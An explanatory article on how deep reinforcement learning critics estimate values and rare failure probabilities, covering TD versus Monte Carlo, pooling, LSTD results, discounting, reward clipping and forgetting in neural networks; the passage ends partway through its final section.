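# Value functions in deep reinforcement learning and the estimation of rare failures

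## What a value function is and how it is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent finds itself in a new situation and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring a higher total reward. Researchers have applied this approach to backgammon, Go, robots, chemical plants and, more recently, language models. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this value.

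A value is an average over possible futures, which is hard to learn when much of it comes from a very rare event. Suppose a drone's shortcut ends in a crash once in several thousand flights. An agent whose flights have all gone well will rate the shortcut too highly, while one that crashed on its second flight may rate it far too low. Either error affects what the agent does next, and therefore the data it learns from.

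### States, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, sets the problem up as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, a description of its situation, and chooses an action *a*. One step later it receives a reward *r*, which is a single number, and enters a new state *s′*. One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

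The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. The requirement matters for rare failures. If worn brakes cause the crashes but the state omits brake wear, a car with worn brakes and an otherwise identical car with good brakes get the same value, however much data is collected.

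A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, but it also determines how much weight later losses receive. A loss on the hundredth step contributes about 37% of its size to the return when γ = 0.99, but only about 0.003% when γ = 0.9, which is negligible for most purposes.

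The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy from there. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in *s*, takes action *a*, and then follows its policy. The expected return is the mean over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A failure therefore contributes its loss multiplied by its probability, even if it is rarely observed.

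### The Bellman equation

The return from now is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking the expected value of both sides gives the Bellman equation in one move:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The expectation averages over the actions the policy might choose and the rewards and next states that might follow. The value of a state equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

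For example, suppose an agent passes through three states in order and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves a state. With γ = 0.9, we can apply the equation to each state in turn, starting from the last. The third state has a value of 1, because only one reward remains. The second has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the first has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71.

Suppose the last move now carries a danger, so that it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Its average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is the new value of the third state. The value of the second state falls to 0.91 and that of the first to about 1.82. The first two moves are unchanged, but their states lose value because of the danger ahead. Value functions are useful for avoiding trouble early because a good estimate at the first state already reflects a hazard two moves away.

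### Learning values from experience

The calculation above used known probabilities. An agent usually lacks them and has to estimate values from what happens to it.

The simplest method waits for the end of each episode (one complete run of the task) and averages the returns that followed each state. This is Monte Carlo estimation. Its averages converge to the true values as the number of visits to each state grows without limit. A common variant keeps a running estimate and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new return:

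V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. After a single step it replaces the unknown remainder of the return with the current estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. TD learning bootstraps, meaning that its target includes an estimate.

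Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between the Monte Carlo and TD rules with a drive home. A commuter leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, but gets stuck behind a slow truck and takes 23. With α = ½, the Monte Carlo rule raises the estimate for the highway exit by 4 minutes, half of the 8-minute error, once the commuter is home. The TD rule updates the estimate during the drive. Ten minutes past the exit, the commuter is behind the truck and expects to need 10 more minutes, for a total of 20 instead of 15, so the rule immediately raises the estimate by 2.5 minutes, half of the difference. Sutton and Barto add that 4 minutes is probably too large a correction, since the truck was probably just bad luck. A correction based on a single crash may be too large for the same reason.

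A second example of theirs is more relevant to failures. An observer sees eight episodes. One begins in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven begin in B; six end with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The obvious estimate of B's value is ¾, but there are two defensible estimates for A. Monte Carlo estimation gives 0, because the only return observed from A was 0. TD learning, run over the same data until its estimates converge, gives ¾, because A led to B and B is worth ¾.

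If the zeros represent crashes, the Monte Carlo answer makes A look fatal, while the TD answer makes A look as safe as B because it draws on all eight visits to B. The TD answer should do better on future data if the process is Markov. But if arriving from A affects the agent in a way that the description of B omits, the TD answer understates the danger of A because it averages over all visits to B. In practice, TD methods have usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks that involve chance, though Sutton and Barto point out that nobody had proved this in general.

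### From values to actions, and the edge of a cliff

To choose actions an agent needs Q, which lets it compare them directly. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, updates the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions *a′* available in the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps trying alternatives, a rule called ε-greedy. With a table of values and suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning converges to the values of the best possible policy, as long as every state-action pair keeps getting updated. An agent that stops taking an action that looks dangerous no longer meets this condition.

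A close relative, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the Q of the action that the agent actually takes next, random or not. Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task shows that this seemingly small change can matter.

The task is a grid with a start and a goal in the two bottom corners and a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Every move gives a reward of −1. A step off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both algorithms used ε = 0.1 and no discount. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the cliff. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. During training, Q-learning collected less reward than Sarsa because its random moves sometimes took it off the cliff.

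With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the agent steps off the edge by accident with probability 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025 at each cell beside the cliff. Each move along the edge therefore has an expected loss of 2.5 from the fall alone, in addition to the usual loss of 1 per move, and an agent that falls must also start again. The detour one row higher adds only two moves to the whole trip, and a single slip there doesn't cause a fall. Sarsa's update includes these slips and so gives the cells at the edge low values, while Q-learning's maximum leaves them out, as if every later move will be the best one.

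Both sets of values are correct, but for different policies. Q-learning's values describe a policy that never takes random actions, for which the path along the edge is best, while Sarsa's describe the policy that generated the data. Sutton and Barto note that both methods end up with the optimal path if ε shrinks gradually to zero. A state has a value only under some policy, and how dangerous it is depends on how the agent will behave after reaching it. To interpret a critic's low risk estimate for a state, one therefore needs to know which policy the estimate describes.

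### Neural networks, actors and critics

The rules so far assume a table with one entry for each state, or for each state and action. Such a table quickly becomes too large to fill in. A robot arm with six joints has 10¹² states even if each joint's angle and speed are divided into only ten levels, and the agent will never visit most of them. A function such as a neural network can replace the table. It takes a description of the state and returns an estimated value, using far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Learning adjusts these parameters to move the output towards the Monte Carlo return or the TD target, often using batches of past experience stored in a replay buffer.

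When states share parameters, updating the value estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Sutton and Barto show this with a simpler approximator than a neural network, one that covers a two-dimensional state space with overlapping circles and gives each circle a weight. Training at one point changes the weight of every circle that contains it, and hence the value of every state inside any of those circles. The larger the circles, the farther the change spreads. One crash can thus lower the estimated value of similar states that the agent has never seen. This is useful if the similarity is real, but if a safe state only looks like a deadly one, it pulls their estimates together.

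Approximation also weakens the guarantees. For approximators that are linear in their parameters, TD learning on data from the agent's own policy is stable, but its long-run squared error can be as much as 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the approximator could achieve. This upper bound is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99, though typical errors may be much smaller. When the updates follow a different distribution of states from the one the policy produces, bootstrapping with an approximator can diverge.

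Q-learning gets its policy directly from the values, by picking the action with the highest Q. This action is hard to find when the choice is a steering angle or a motor voltage, because there are infinitely many options to compare. Actor–critic methods use two networks. The actor is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs probabilities for actions. The critic estimates the value of the state. After each action, the algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic had predicted. In the simplest version, this is the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The algorithm then adjusts the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and trains the critic to reduce its prediction error.

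In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses the actions, and developers often discard the critic after training. However, the critic's errors can still affect the actor's behavior. If the critic overrates the states that a risky action leads to, the action's estimated advantage is positive in every episode that ends well, and the actor learns to take it more often.

### The probability of failure is also a value

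These definitions allow the reward to mark something undesirable, such as a failure. Suppose the reward is 1 when the agent enters a failure state, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step, with γ = 1. The return of an episode is then 1 if a failure occurred and 0 otherwise. The mean of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so *V*(*s*) is the probability that the agent will fail if it starts from *s* and follows its policy.

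Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove this and call the result the risk of a state. They also define the risk of an action, just as Q extends V. They assign the cost of 1 slightly differently, to the step from the error state into an absorbing state where nothing further happens, so each failure counts exactly once and an error state itself has a risk of 1.

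They want a second value function partly for moral reasons. In a chemical plant the return might be the yield, and they think it inappropriate to count an explosion that could kill people as a loss of yield. They also have a practical reason. A large penalty for failure will generally make an optimal policy avoid it, but the resulting value mixes reward and danger, so it can't be used to tell how probable the failure is.

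Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, use the same construction to test finished policies, with a reward of 1 on entering a set of rare events. The ordinary learning rules carry over. For failure probabilities the TD update is simply

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

A random walk in Sutton and Barto shows how this rule behaves. The walk starts in the middle of a row of five states, A to E, moves left or right with equal probability, and ends when it leaves the row. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 1, and leaving on the left gives 0. If the right exit counts as a failure, the true failure probabilities from A to E are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. In the book's example run, every estimate started at 0.5. The first walk ended on the left and changed only the estimate for A, which fell to 0.45 with α = 0.1.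 Every earlier step was between two states with equal estimates and gave no reward, so its TD error was zero. Under this rule, information about an outcome first reaches the state next to it and moves back to earlier states on later walks.

Several variants of the construction exist. *EigenSafe* (2025) defines the probability of staying in a safe set until time *t* recursively. The probability starts at 1 inside the set and 0 outside, and each step averages the previous values over the possible next states. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) writes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state as an expected sum of costs, minimises it, and keeps the states from which some policy brings it below a chosen tolerance.

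*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) points out that, without a discount, the Bellman equation for the probability of becoming unsafe can have several bounded solutions, one of which gives every state a failure probability of 1. For example, if a machine stays in one safe state forever, the equation for that state is V(s) = V(s), which any number satisfies. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every episode eventually ends. The alternative is to use a discount. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the value of arriving safely at a base set of states, and its discounted Bellman equation has a unique bounded solution. But a discounted value depends on when the event happens as well as on whether it does. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to occur on the hundredth step gets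 a value of about 0.37, even though its probability is 1.

### Two routes

A choice between two routes shows the difficulty with hardly any machinery. An agent makes the same delivery again and again. The fast route pays 10, except that once in 1,000 trips it ends in a failure that costs 20,000. The safe route always pays 5. The value of the fast route is

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 20,000 = −10.01

so the safe route is better by 15.01 a trip. Yet on 999 trips in 1,000 the fast route pays twice as much.

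The agent should take the fast route only if it fails less than about once in 4,000 trips. A learner thus has to tell a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 4,000, and most of its trips look identical in both cases. Until the first failure, the average return on the fast route is exactly 10, and a separate estimate of the failure probability, built as above from observed trips, is exactly 0. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that to learn Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function by TD methods, an agent must visit the error states repeatedly, which in the tasks at issue means repeated car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies. On the fast route, an agent reaches an error state on average once in 1,000 trips.

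## How a few failures become an estimate of risk

### One state and 500 trips

Suppose that a large number of agents learn separately about the two routes. Each takes the fast route 500 times and averages what its trips paid, which is Monte Carlo estimation for a single state. Every trip fails with probability 0.001, whatever happened on the trips before. The chance of 500 trips without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. An agent with *k* failures ends up with the estimate

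(10 × (500 − k) − 20,000k) ÷ 500 = 10 − 40.02k

and the binomial distribution gives the share of agents for each *k*.

| Failures in 500 trips | Share of agents | Estimated value of the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | +10.00 |
| 1 | 30.3% | −30.02 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −70.04 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | −110.06 or lower |

The expected number of failures is 0.5, so the average estimate over all agents is 10 − 40.02 × 0.5 = −10.01, exactly the true value. But the 61% of agents that had no failure overestimate the route's value by 20 points, and all the others underestimate it by at least 20. A developer who trains one agent gets only one of the estimates in this table, most likely the one in the top row.

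The lopsidedness decreases slowly. The share of agents without a failure drops below half after 693 trips, but it is 37% after 1,000 and still 5% after 3,000. But even a count of zero failures allows an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Why precision costs 1/p

The same calculation works for any failure probability *p*. Let an agent estimate *p* by the share of its *n* trips that failed. This share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing its standard deviation by *p* gives the relative error:

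√((1 − p) ÷ (np)) ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

The expected number of failures is *np*, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the agent has met, and uneventful trips add almost nothing. When failures are rare, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/*p* trips. That is 100,000 trips for the fast route and 100 million for an event with a probability of one in a million. Estimating a fair coin's chance of heads with the same relative error takes 100 tosses.

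The absolute error, by contrast, shrinks as events become rarer. After 500 trips the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate is only 0.0014, but that is larger than the true rate of 0.001. A good trip and a bad one differ by 20,010 points, so the error in the value of the route is 28 points. Rare failures noticeably affect a value function only when the loss is large enough to make up for their small probability, and that large loss also magnifies the error.

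Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, give the same rule for Monte Carlo estimates in general and call it "fatal" for very small probabilities. Xu and colleagues measured failure rates in a small grid world where the true rate was about 0.004. Ordinary Monte Carlo estimation took some 19,300 episodes to settle, and the results still had a standard deviation of 10 to 13% of the true rate. The rule gives 11% for that many independent trials.

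### What a constant step size remembers

A plain average gives every trip the same weight. Critics usually learn with a constant step size α instead, because the policy keeps changing and old returns go out of date. With α = 0.01, a return from *m* trips ago has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99ᵐ, so returns more than a few hundred trips old have little effect on the estimate.

Take an agent whose estimate for the fast route stands at +10 when the first failure comes. The update is

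10 + 0.01 × (−20,000 − 10) = −190.1

which is 180 points below the true value. If the agent nevertheless kept taking the fast route, its estimate would recover as 10 − 200.1 × 0.99ᵐ. After 368 uneventful trips it would be back above 5, the value of the safe route, and the fast route would look like the better choice again. The average wait for the next failure is 1,000 trips, and 69% of the time the agent gets through 368 trips without one.

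Over a long run this estimate averages −10.01, the correct value, but it is above 5 on about 69% of trips. One agent's estimate now varies over time, just as the estimates in the table varied between agents. More data doesn't help, because the effect of old failures on the estimate fades as fast as new failures arrive.

A smaller step size makes the effect of each failure last longer. At α = 0.0001, a failure moves the estimate by only 2 points, and that effect takes about 7,000 trips to halve. In the long run, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 around the true value. But the smaller step size also slows learning. If the estimate starts at +10, its expected value takes nearly 2,900 trips to fall below 5.

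Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, ran into this trade-off in a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and if the network had no spare links, a failure left traffic undelivered and brought a heavy penalty. Because rewards ranged from −10⁷ to 10⁵, they started with a step size of 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) and lowered it from there. They used TD(λ), a family of learning rules that mixes TD and Monte Carlo targets, and set λ = 1, which relies on whole returns much as Monte Carlo estimation does. Over 2,000 episodes of ten simulated years each, the estimates had high variance and converged slowly, though they reached the right value on longer runs.

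### Pooling at a junction

TD learning can learn more from the same failures when different trips pass through the same states. Suppose the agent chooses among 100 roads. Each road leads to the same badly designed junction on 1% of trips, and 10% of visits to the junction end in a crash, so every road has a crash probability of 0.001 per trip. The agent drives each road 1,000 times.

Monte Carlo estimation uses only a road's own record to estimate its risk. Each road has an expected crash count of one, so the relative error of its estimate is about 100%. On average, 37 of the 100 roads have no crash on record and get an estimated risk of zero.

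TD learning splits the problem. It first estimates the danger of the junction from all 1,000 or so visits to it, of which about 100 ended in a crash. The relative error of that estimate is √(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%. It then multiplies the result by the share of trips on which a given road led to the junction. That share rests on about ten visits, so its relative error is √(0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000)), or 31.5%. The squares of the two errors add up:

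√(0.095² + 0.315²) ≈ 0.33

A Monte Carlo learner would need about 9,250 trips per road to reach a relative error of 33%. TD learning also removes nearly all the estimates of zero risk, since a road now gets one only if it never led to the junction, which has a chance of about 4 in 100,000. Most of the remaining error comes from counting visits to the junction, which are ten times as common as crashes.

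Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, use the same structure with 100 versions of a webpage that all lead to one checkout page, where few visitors complete a purchase. Their main theorem quantifies the benefit of pooling. As the data grow, the mean squared error of TD divided by that of Monte Carlo approaches what they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a state *s*, this coefficient is a weighted average, over the states that may follow, of the fraction of all visits to each state that came through *s*. States that often follow *s* and contribute much of the uncertainty get more weight. In the road example, each road accounts for 1% of visits to the junction, while the road itself counts with a fraction of 1. The weighted average is 0.108, and its square root, 0.33, is the ratio between the two errors found above.

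If no other trips reach the states that follow *s*, the coefficient is 1 and TD has no advantage over Monte Carlo. This is true in the two-route example, where a failure on the fast route follows the choice directly, with no shared state in between. Both methods therefore produce the same estimate, and the table above holds for both.

Cheikhi and Russo find that TD's advantage over Monte Carlo is larger when the aim is to compare two states. They simulated a process with five states in each layer and up to 120 layers, using 2,000 trajectories. TD's squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's for the value of a single starting state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two starting states. When paths from two states meet, TD uses the same estimate for everything after the meeting point. An error in that estimate cancels in the difference if both states lead there equally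 often, but it distorts the comparison if one of them bypasses that point. This matters for actor–critic methods, which learn from differences between values.

As with states A and B earlier, pooling gives wrong estimates if the risk depends on how the agent arrived. Suppose one of the 100 roads is a steep descent, and cars that come from it crash on half their visits to the junction. If the state records only that a car is at the junction, TD applies the junction's average crash rate to this road and estimates its risk at about 0.001 per trip, when the true risk is 0.005. Including the road of arrival in the state would remove the bias, but then no two roads would share a state and, as Cheikhi and Russo point out, TD would do no better than Monte Carlo. They leave open how to find a representation that omits enough detail to allow pooling but keeps enough to be accurate.

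### Small probabilities from short stretches of data

When several shared stages follow one another, the reductions in required data multiply. Imagine a drone that sinks through ten levels before it hits the ground. At each level it sinks to the next with probability 0.1, and otherwise it recovers and the flight ends safely. A flight that starts at the top therefore crashes with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Monte Carlo estimation would take about 100 billion flights to reach a relative error of 31%. With 1,000 observations at each level instead, each of the ten estimated probabilities has a relative error of 9.5%, and their product has a relative error of about 31%. This estimate uses only 10,000 observed steps, and the records need not include any flight that went from the top to the ground.

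Cheng and Weare prove that something like this holds far beyond such simple chains. They ask whether a learner can predict a rare event under a fixed policy from records much shorter than the typical wait for the event. Their data consist of *M* independent records, each τ steps long, which is too short for Monte Carlo estimation.

Their learner uses least-squares TD (LSTD). It counts how often each state led to each other state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and solves the Bellman equations for all states at once as a system of linear equations. For a table of values, this directly gives the answer TD would reach if it ran over the same data until it converged.

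When the typical wait for the event is much longer than τ, the solution of the linear system can be extremely sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Classical theory about linear equations therefore suggests that the method should fail, because in the worst case, where errors have an arbitrary pattern, they would cancel the savings from using short snippets. Cheng and Weare argue that the errors instead have a special pattern, in which smaller probabilities have smaller errors. Each estimated transition probability is a frequency, so its variance is at most proportional to the probability itself.

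For values that depend only on how the episode ends, such as a failure probability, this leads to the bound

relative variance ≤ Σ S(k, ℓ) ÷ (μ(k) × Q(k, ℓ)²)

Dividing the relative variance by *M* gives the squared relative error in a large sample. The sum runs over all pairs of different states *k* and *ℓ* where *k* is not an end state. S(k, ℓ) is the probability of being at ℓ one snippet after starting at *k*, and μ(k) is the share of snippets that start at *k*. Q(k, ℓ) is the probability that the process, observed every τ steps, gets from *k* to ℓ by any path before it returns to *k* or ends somewhere else. The formula doesn't include the expected wait for the event.

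The term depends on the ratio of S to Q². If a state is hard to reach in one jump but easy to reach through intermediate states, Q is much larger than S and the term is small. If a direct jump is the only way, Q equals S and the term becomes 1 ÷ (μS). For the fast route, with S = 0.001 and every snippet starting there, the term is 1,000, which is the 1/p of Monte Carlo estimation. TD therefore has an advantage over Monte Carlo only when failures build up through recognisable stages, and a failure that comes without warning from a normal state is equally hard to estimate with either method.

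Cheng and Weare then let the number of states *n* grow and make three assumptions:

- Every state in which the process is still running receives at least some fixed fraction of 1/n of the starting points.
- Moves whose probability exceeds a threshold *c* connect every such state to every other state, including the end states, and *c* does not shrink as *n* grows.
- Direct moves between states that are *d* such steps apart have probabilities that fall off at least as fast as exp(−βd²), for some fixed β.

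Under these assumptions, the relative variance of LSTD grows no faster than n³, while for Monte Carlo both the relative variance and the length of the runs can grow exponentially. The constant in front of n³ contains the factor exp((ln c)²/β), so it becomes very large when a transition between stages is unlikely.

The experiments used a row of *n* states in which the process moves only between neighbours. The process has three resting places, at the two ends and in the middle, and takes exponentially longer to leave them as *n* grows. The first problem was to estimate how long the process takes to reach either end. For starts near the middle, the lower bound on this time grows like exp(3n/8π), increasing by a factor of about 1,300 between n = 20 and n = 80, while n³ increases by a factor of 64. The second problem was to estimate the probability of reaching the right end before the left. For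 starts close to the left end, this probability shrinks exponentially with *n*.

With starting points spread evenly over the row and snippets of a single step, the relative variance of LSTD grew more slowly than n³ on both problems. The theory concerns large samples, so Cheng and Weare also repeated the estimation 30,000 times with 10n³ snippets and found that the actual errors agreed well with the predicted ones. The relative error of Monte Carlo grew exponentially. Polynomial growth can still require a lot of data, since 10n³ snippets for a row of 80 states is 5.12 million.

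The length of the snippets matters too. In a slower version of the process with 40 states, the best length was about 30 steps. In shorter snippets the process mostly stayed where it was, and estimates from much longer ones approached the Monte Carlo estimate, which had a larger error.

### When the data miss the dangerous states

The good results required starting points spread along the whole row. When Cheng and Weare instead drew them from the distribution that a long natural run would produce, nearly all the data came from the resting places, and the relative variance grew exponentially with *n*. For *n* = 80 the estimator usually failed because the equations no longer had a unique solution. In the drone example, only one natural flight in a billion reaches the tenth level, so somebody would have to place the drone there on purpose.

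This is a serious restriction for reinforcement learning, because agents normally learn from their own experience, and a competent agent seldom comes close to disaster. In *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, Mou and Qian (2024) study how much of TD's advantage remains when the data cover the states incompletely. They assume that every run continues to its end, as Monte Carlo estimation requires, but place no condition on how often most states occur. If the data contain enough visits to the state of interest, TD is at least about as accurate as Monte Carlo, even when most other states are missing. The better the data cover the states that usually follow, the more TD improves on Monte Carlo.

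In a simulated random walk on a network of 100,000 states, TD had a smaller error than Monte Carlo while most states were still unobserved. With 128,000 runs, TD's squared error was about a sixth of Monte Carlo's. On a square grid of 10,000 states, TD was close to the best accuracy the theory allows after only 45 runs. Those runs had visited just 4.4% of the states, but these accounted for nearly all the visits expected after the state being evaluated.

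For rare failures, the relevant result is a lower bound on the error of any method. Suppose that with probability *q* the process moves from the state of interest into a region of states so rare that each is unlikely to appear in the data. The worst-case squared error then includes a term proportional to *q* divided by the number of visits to the state of interest, because no estimator can pool information about unvisited states. Mou and Qian's guarantees also concern absolute error, with rewards of at most 1 per step, so an error that is acceptable for an ordinary return may be many times larger than a small failure probability.

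### Slow convergence, and neural networks

LSTD solves all the equations at once, whereas most deep reinforcement learning takes small steps towards the solution. Cheng and Weare warn that ordinary online TD will converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. Strahan, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation*. They treat TD as an approximate form of Richardson iteration, a classical procedure that inserts the current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new estimates, and repeats. It needs a number of rounds proportional to the average time until the process ends, divided by the length of the snippets. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps on average and each update looks one step ahead, the largest part of the error shrinks by only about 0.1%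 per round and takes some 700 rounds to halve.

Strahan and colleagues tested the iterative method with neural networks on a standard problem from chemistry, in which a particle moves at random across a landscape with several valleys. They estimated the probability that the particle reaches one valley before another. Chemists call this probability the committor, and it has the same form as a failure probability. The method worked well when the valley between these two was shallow. When they deepened it so that the particle stayed there for a long time, the estimates were still wrong after hundreds of rounds, each with thousands of gradient steps. They then trained a second function along with the first to capture the part of the error that shrank most slowly. Four rounds with this second function and ten ordinary rounds gave a good result.

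They also changed the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. Squared error barely penalises large relative errors in small probabilities. If the true value is 0.001 and the network outputs 0.0001, the squared error is less than one in a million, yet the risk is wrong by a factor of ten. A loss related to the one used in logistic regression gave more accurate values near 0 and 1 without making the rest worse. The same problem affects evaluation. *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) points out that rare regions may contribute almost nothing to an average error, so a network can score well overall and still be badly wrong in those regions.

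Most work on neural networks for this kind of problem comes from the study of molecules, where the rare event is a change of shape and the laws of motion take the place of a policy. Strahan, Finkel and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data*, trained networks on short snippets before Cheng and Weare's proof existed. A review, *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026), describes the iterative versions as close relatives of TD learning. These methods work but need careful tuning. In *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (2025), a network with two layers of 100 units often took more than 10,000 optimisation steps to train, especially with short snippets. It also needed batches of at least 1,000 snippets and a learning rate just below the point where training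 became unstable.

*Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) goes further by using the current estimate to steer the simulated molecule towards the rare event. Bootstrapping lets the runs stop before they reach any outcome. The method handled systems up to a small protein in water, with thousands of atoms. That result is encouraging for neural networks in general, but the method needs a simulator that the learner can steer.

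Cheng and Weare prove their result only for the tabular case and leave continuous spaces to future work. The molecular results also come from systems with fixed dynamics, whereas a critic in reinforcement learning has to track a policy that changes while the critic learns.

In an older experiment, Frank and colleagues tested TD without such favourable conditions. They built random environments with ten ordinary states, each of which led with probability 0.001 to a single rare state. The reward for reaching the rare state was about 10,000. They compared TD with methods that made the rare event more common in simulation. TD received 2,300 transitions for every one that the other methods got, which gave it a 90% chance of meeting the rare event at least once in each such batch, but its estimates were still less accurate than theirs. This is consistent with Cheng and Weare, because the rare state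 was one improbable jump away from every ordinary state, with no intermediate stages to learn from, and the experiment used incremental TD.

### How discounting and clipping shrink a failure

So far the calculation has used the full loss of 20,000. Developers often reduce this loss, sometimes unintentionally, by how they define the return.

One way is the discount factor. Suppose the fast route pays 10 at once, but on one trip in 1,000 it causes hidden damage that leads to the loss of 20,000 only 500 steps later. At γ = 0.99, a loss 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7% of its size, which leaves about 131. The value of the fast route is then

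0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 131 ≈ 9.86

and an agent with a perfect critic will choose it over the safe route. The estimate contains no error that more failures could correct, because it is the right answer for the discounted return. With these numbers, the fast route wins whenever the loss arrives 139 or more steps after the choice.

Cheikhi and Russo mention that discounting has the same effect as a fixed chance that the episode ends at each step, regardless of what the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance is 1%, so the episode lasts 100 steps on average and rarely reaches step 500.

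At γ = 0.999 the delayed loss keeps 61% of its size, and the safe route is again the better one. But a longer horizon makes learning harder. Each exact round of Bellman updates is guaranteed only to shrink the largest error to γ times its previous size, so halving it can take up to 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and up to 693 at 0.999. Cheng and Weare, who use no discount, remark that a smaller γ generally makes prediction easier. That is partly because distant events count for less. Even Frank and colleagues, who studied rare events, used discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95. At 0.95, a loss 100 steps away keeps only 0.6% of its size.

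Reward clipping limits every reward to a fixed range before the agent learns from it. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same step size would suit games with very different scores. Clipping also protects a network from extreme updates. With a squared-error loss, an error of 20,000 produces a gradient 4,000 times as large as an error of 5, so a single failure can distort the value estimates of many unrelated states.

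Clipping provides this protection by discarding the size of the loss. In the two-route example, clipping rewards to between −10 and 10 leaves the ordinary rewards unchanged. The fast route is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98, almost 5 points more than the safe route. Any lower limit that cuts the loss to less than 4,990 reverses the correct ranking. With the Atari range, the rewards of 10 and 5 both become 1, so the routes are nearly tied, at 0.998 for the fast route and 1 for the safe one. In both cases, the critic's estimates of the clipped values can be perfect and still carry no information about how bad the failure is.

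Dividing all rewards by 20,000 would keep the correct ranking and reduce the loss to −1. But it would also shrink the difference between payments of 10 and 5 to 0.00025, which a network may not be able to distinguish from noise. Frank and colleagues left their penalties at full size, so their network experiment needed a tiny step size.

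## Why neural networks forget failures, and how replay keeps them

A table keeps its estimate for a state unchanged until the agent returns to that state, but a neural network's estimate can change sooner because every update changes parameters that other states share. A critic can therefore learn from a crash and later lose what it learned, once the policy has improved and the training data no longer includes crashes.

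### How ordinary updates overwrite a rare estimate

Write f(x) for the critic's output in state *x* and ∇f(x) for its gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. A small training step on *x* changes the output there, and it also changes the output for any other state *y*. To a first approximation, the change at *y* equals the change at *x* times

∇f(x) · ∇f(y) ÷ |∇f(x)|²

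This ratio is zero for two different entries in a table. Suppose that in a network it is 0.5 between a state at the edge of a cliff, correctly valued at −100, and a state further inland. As the agent gets better at its task, the inland value rises from 20 to 60, which lifts the estimate at the edge by 20 points, to −80. While the agent still falls now and then, updates at the edge pull the estimate back down, but this correction ends once the agent stops falling.

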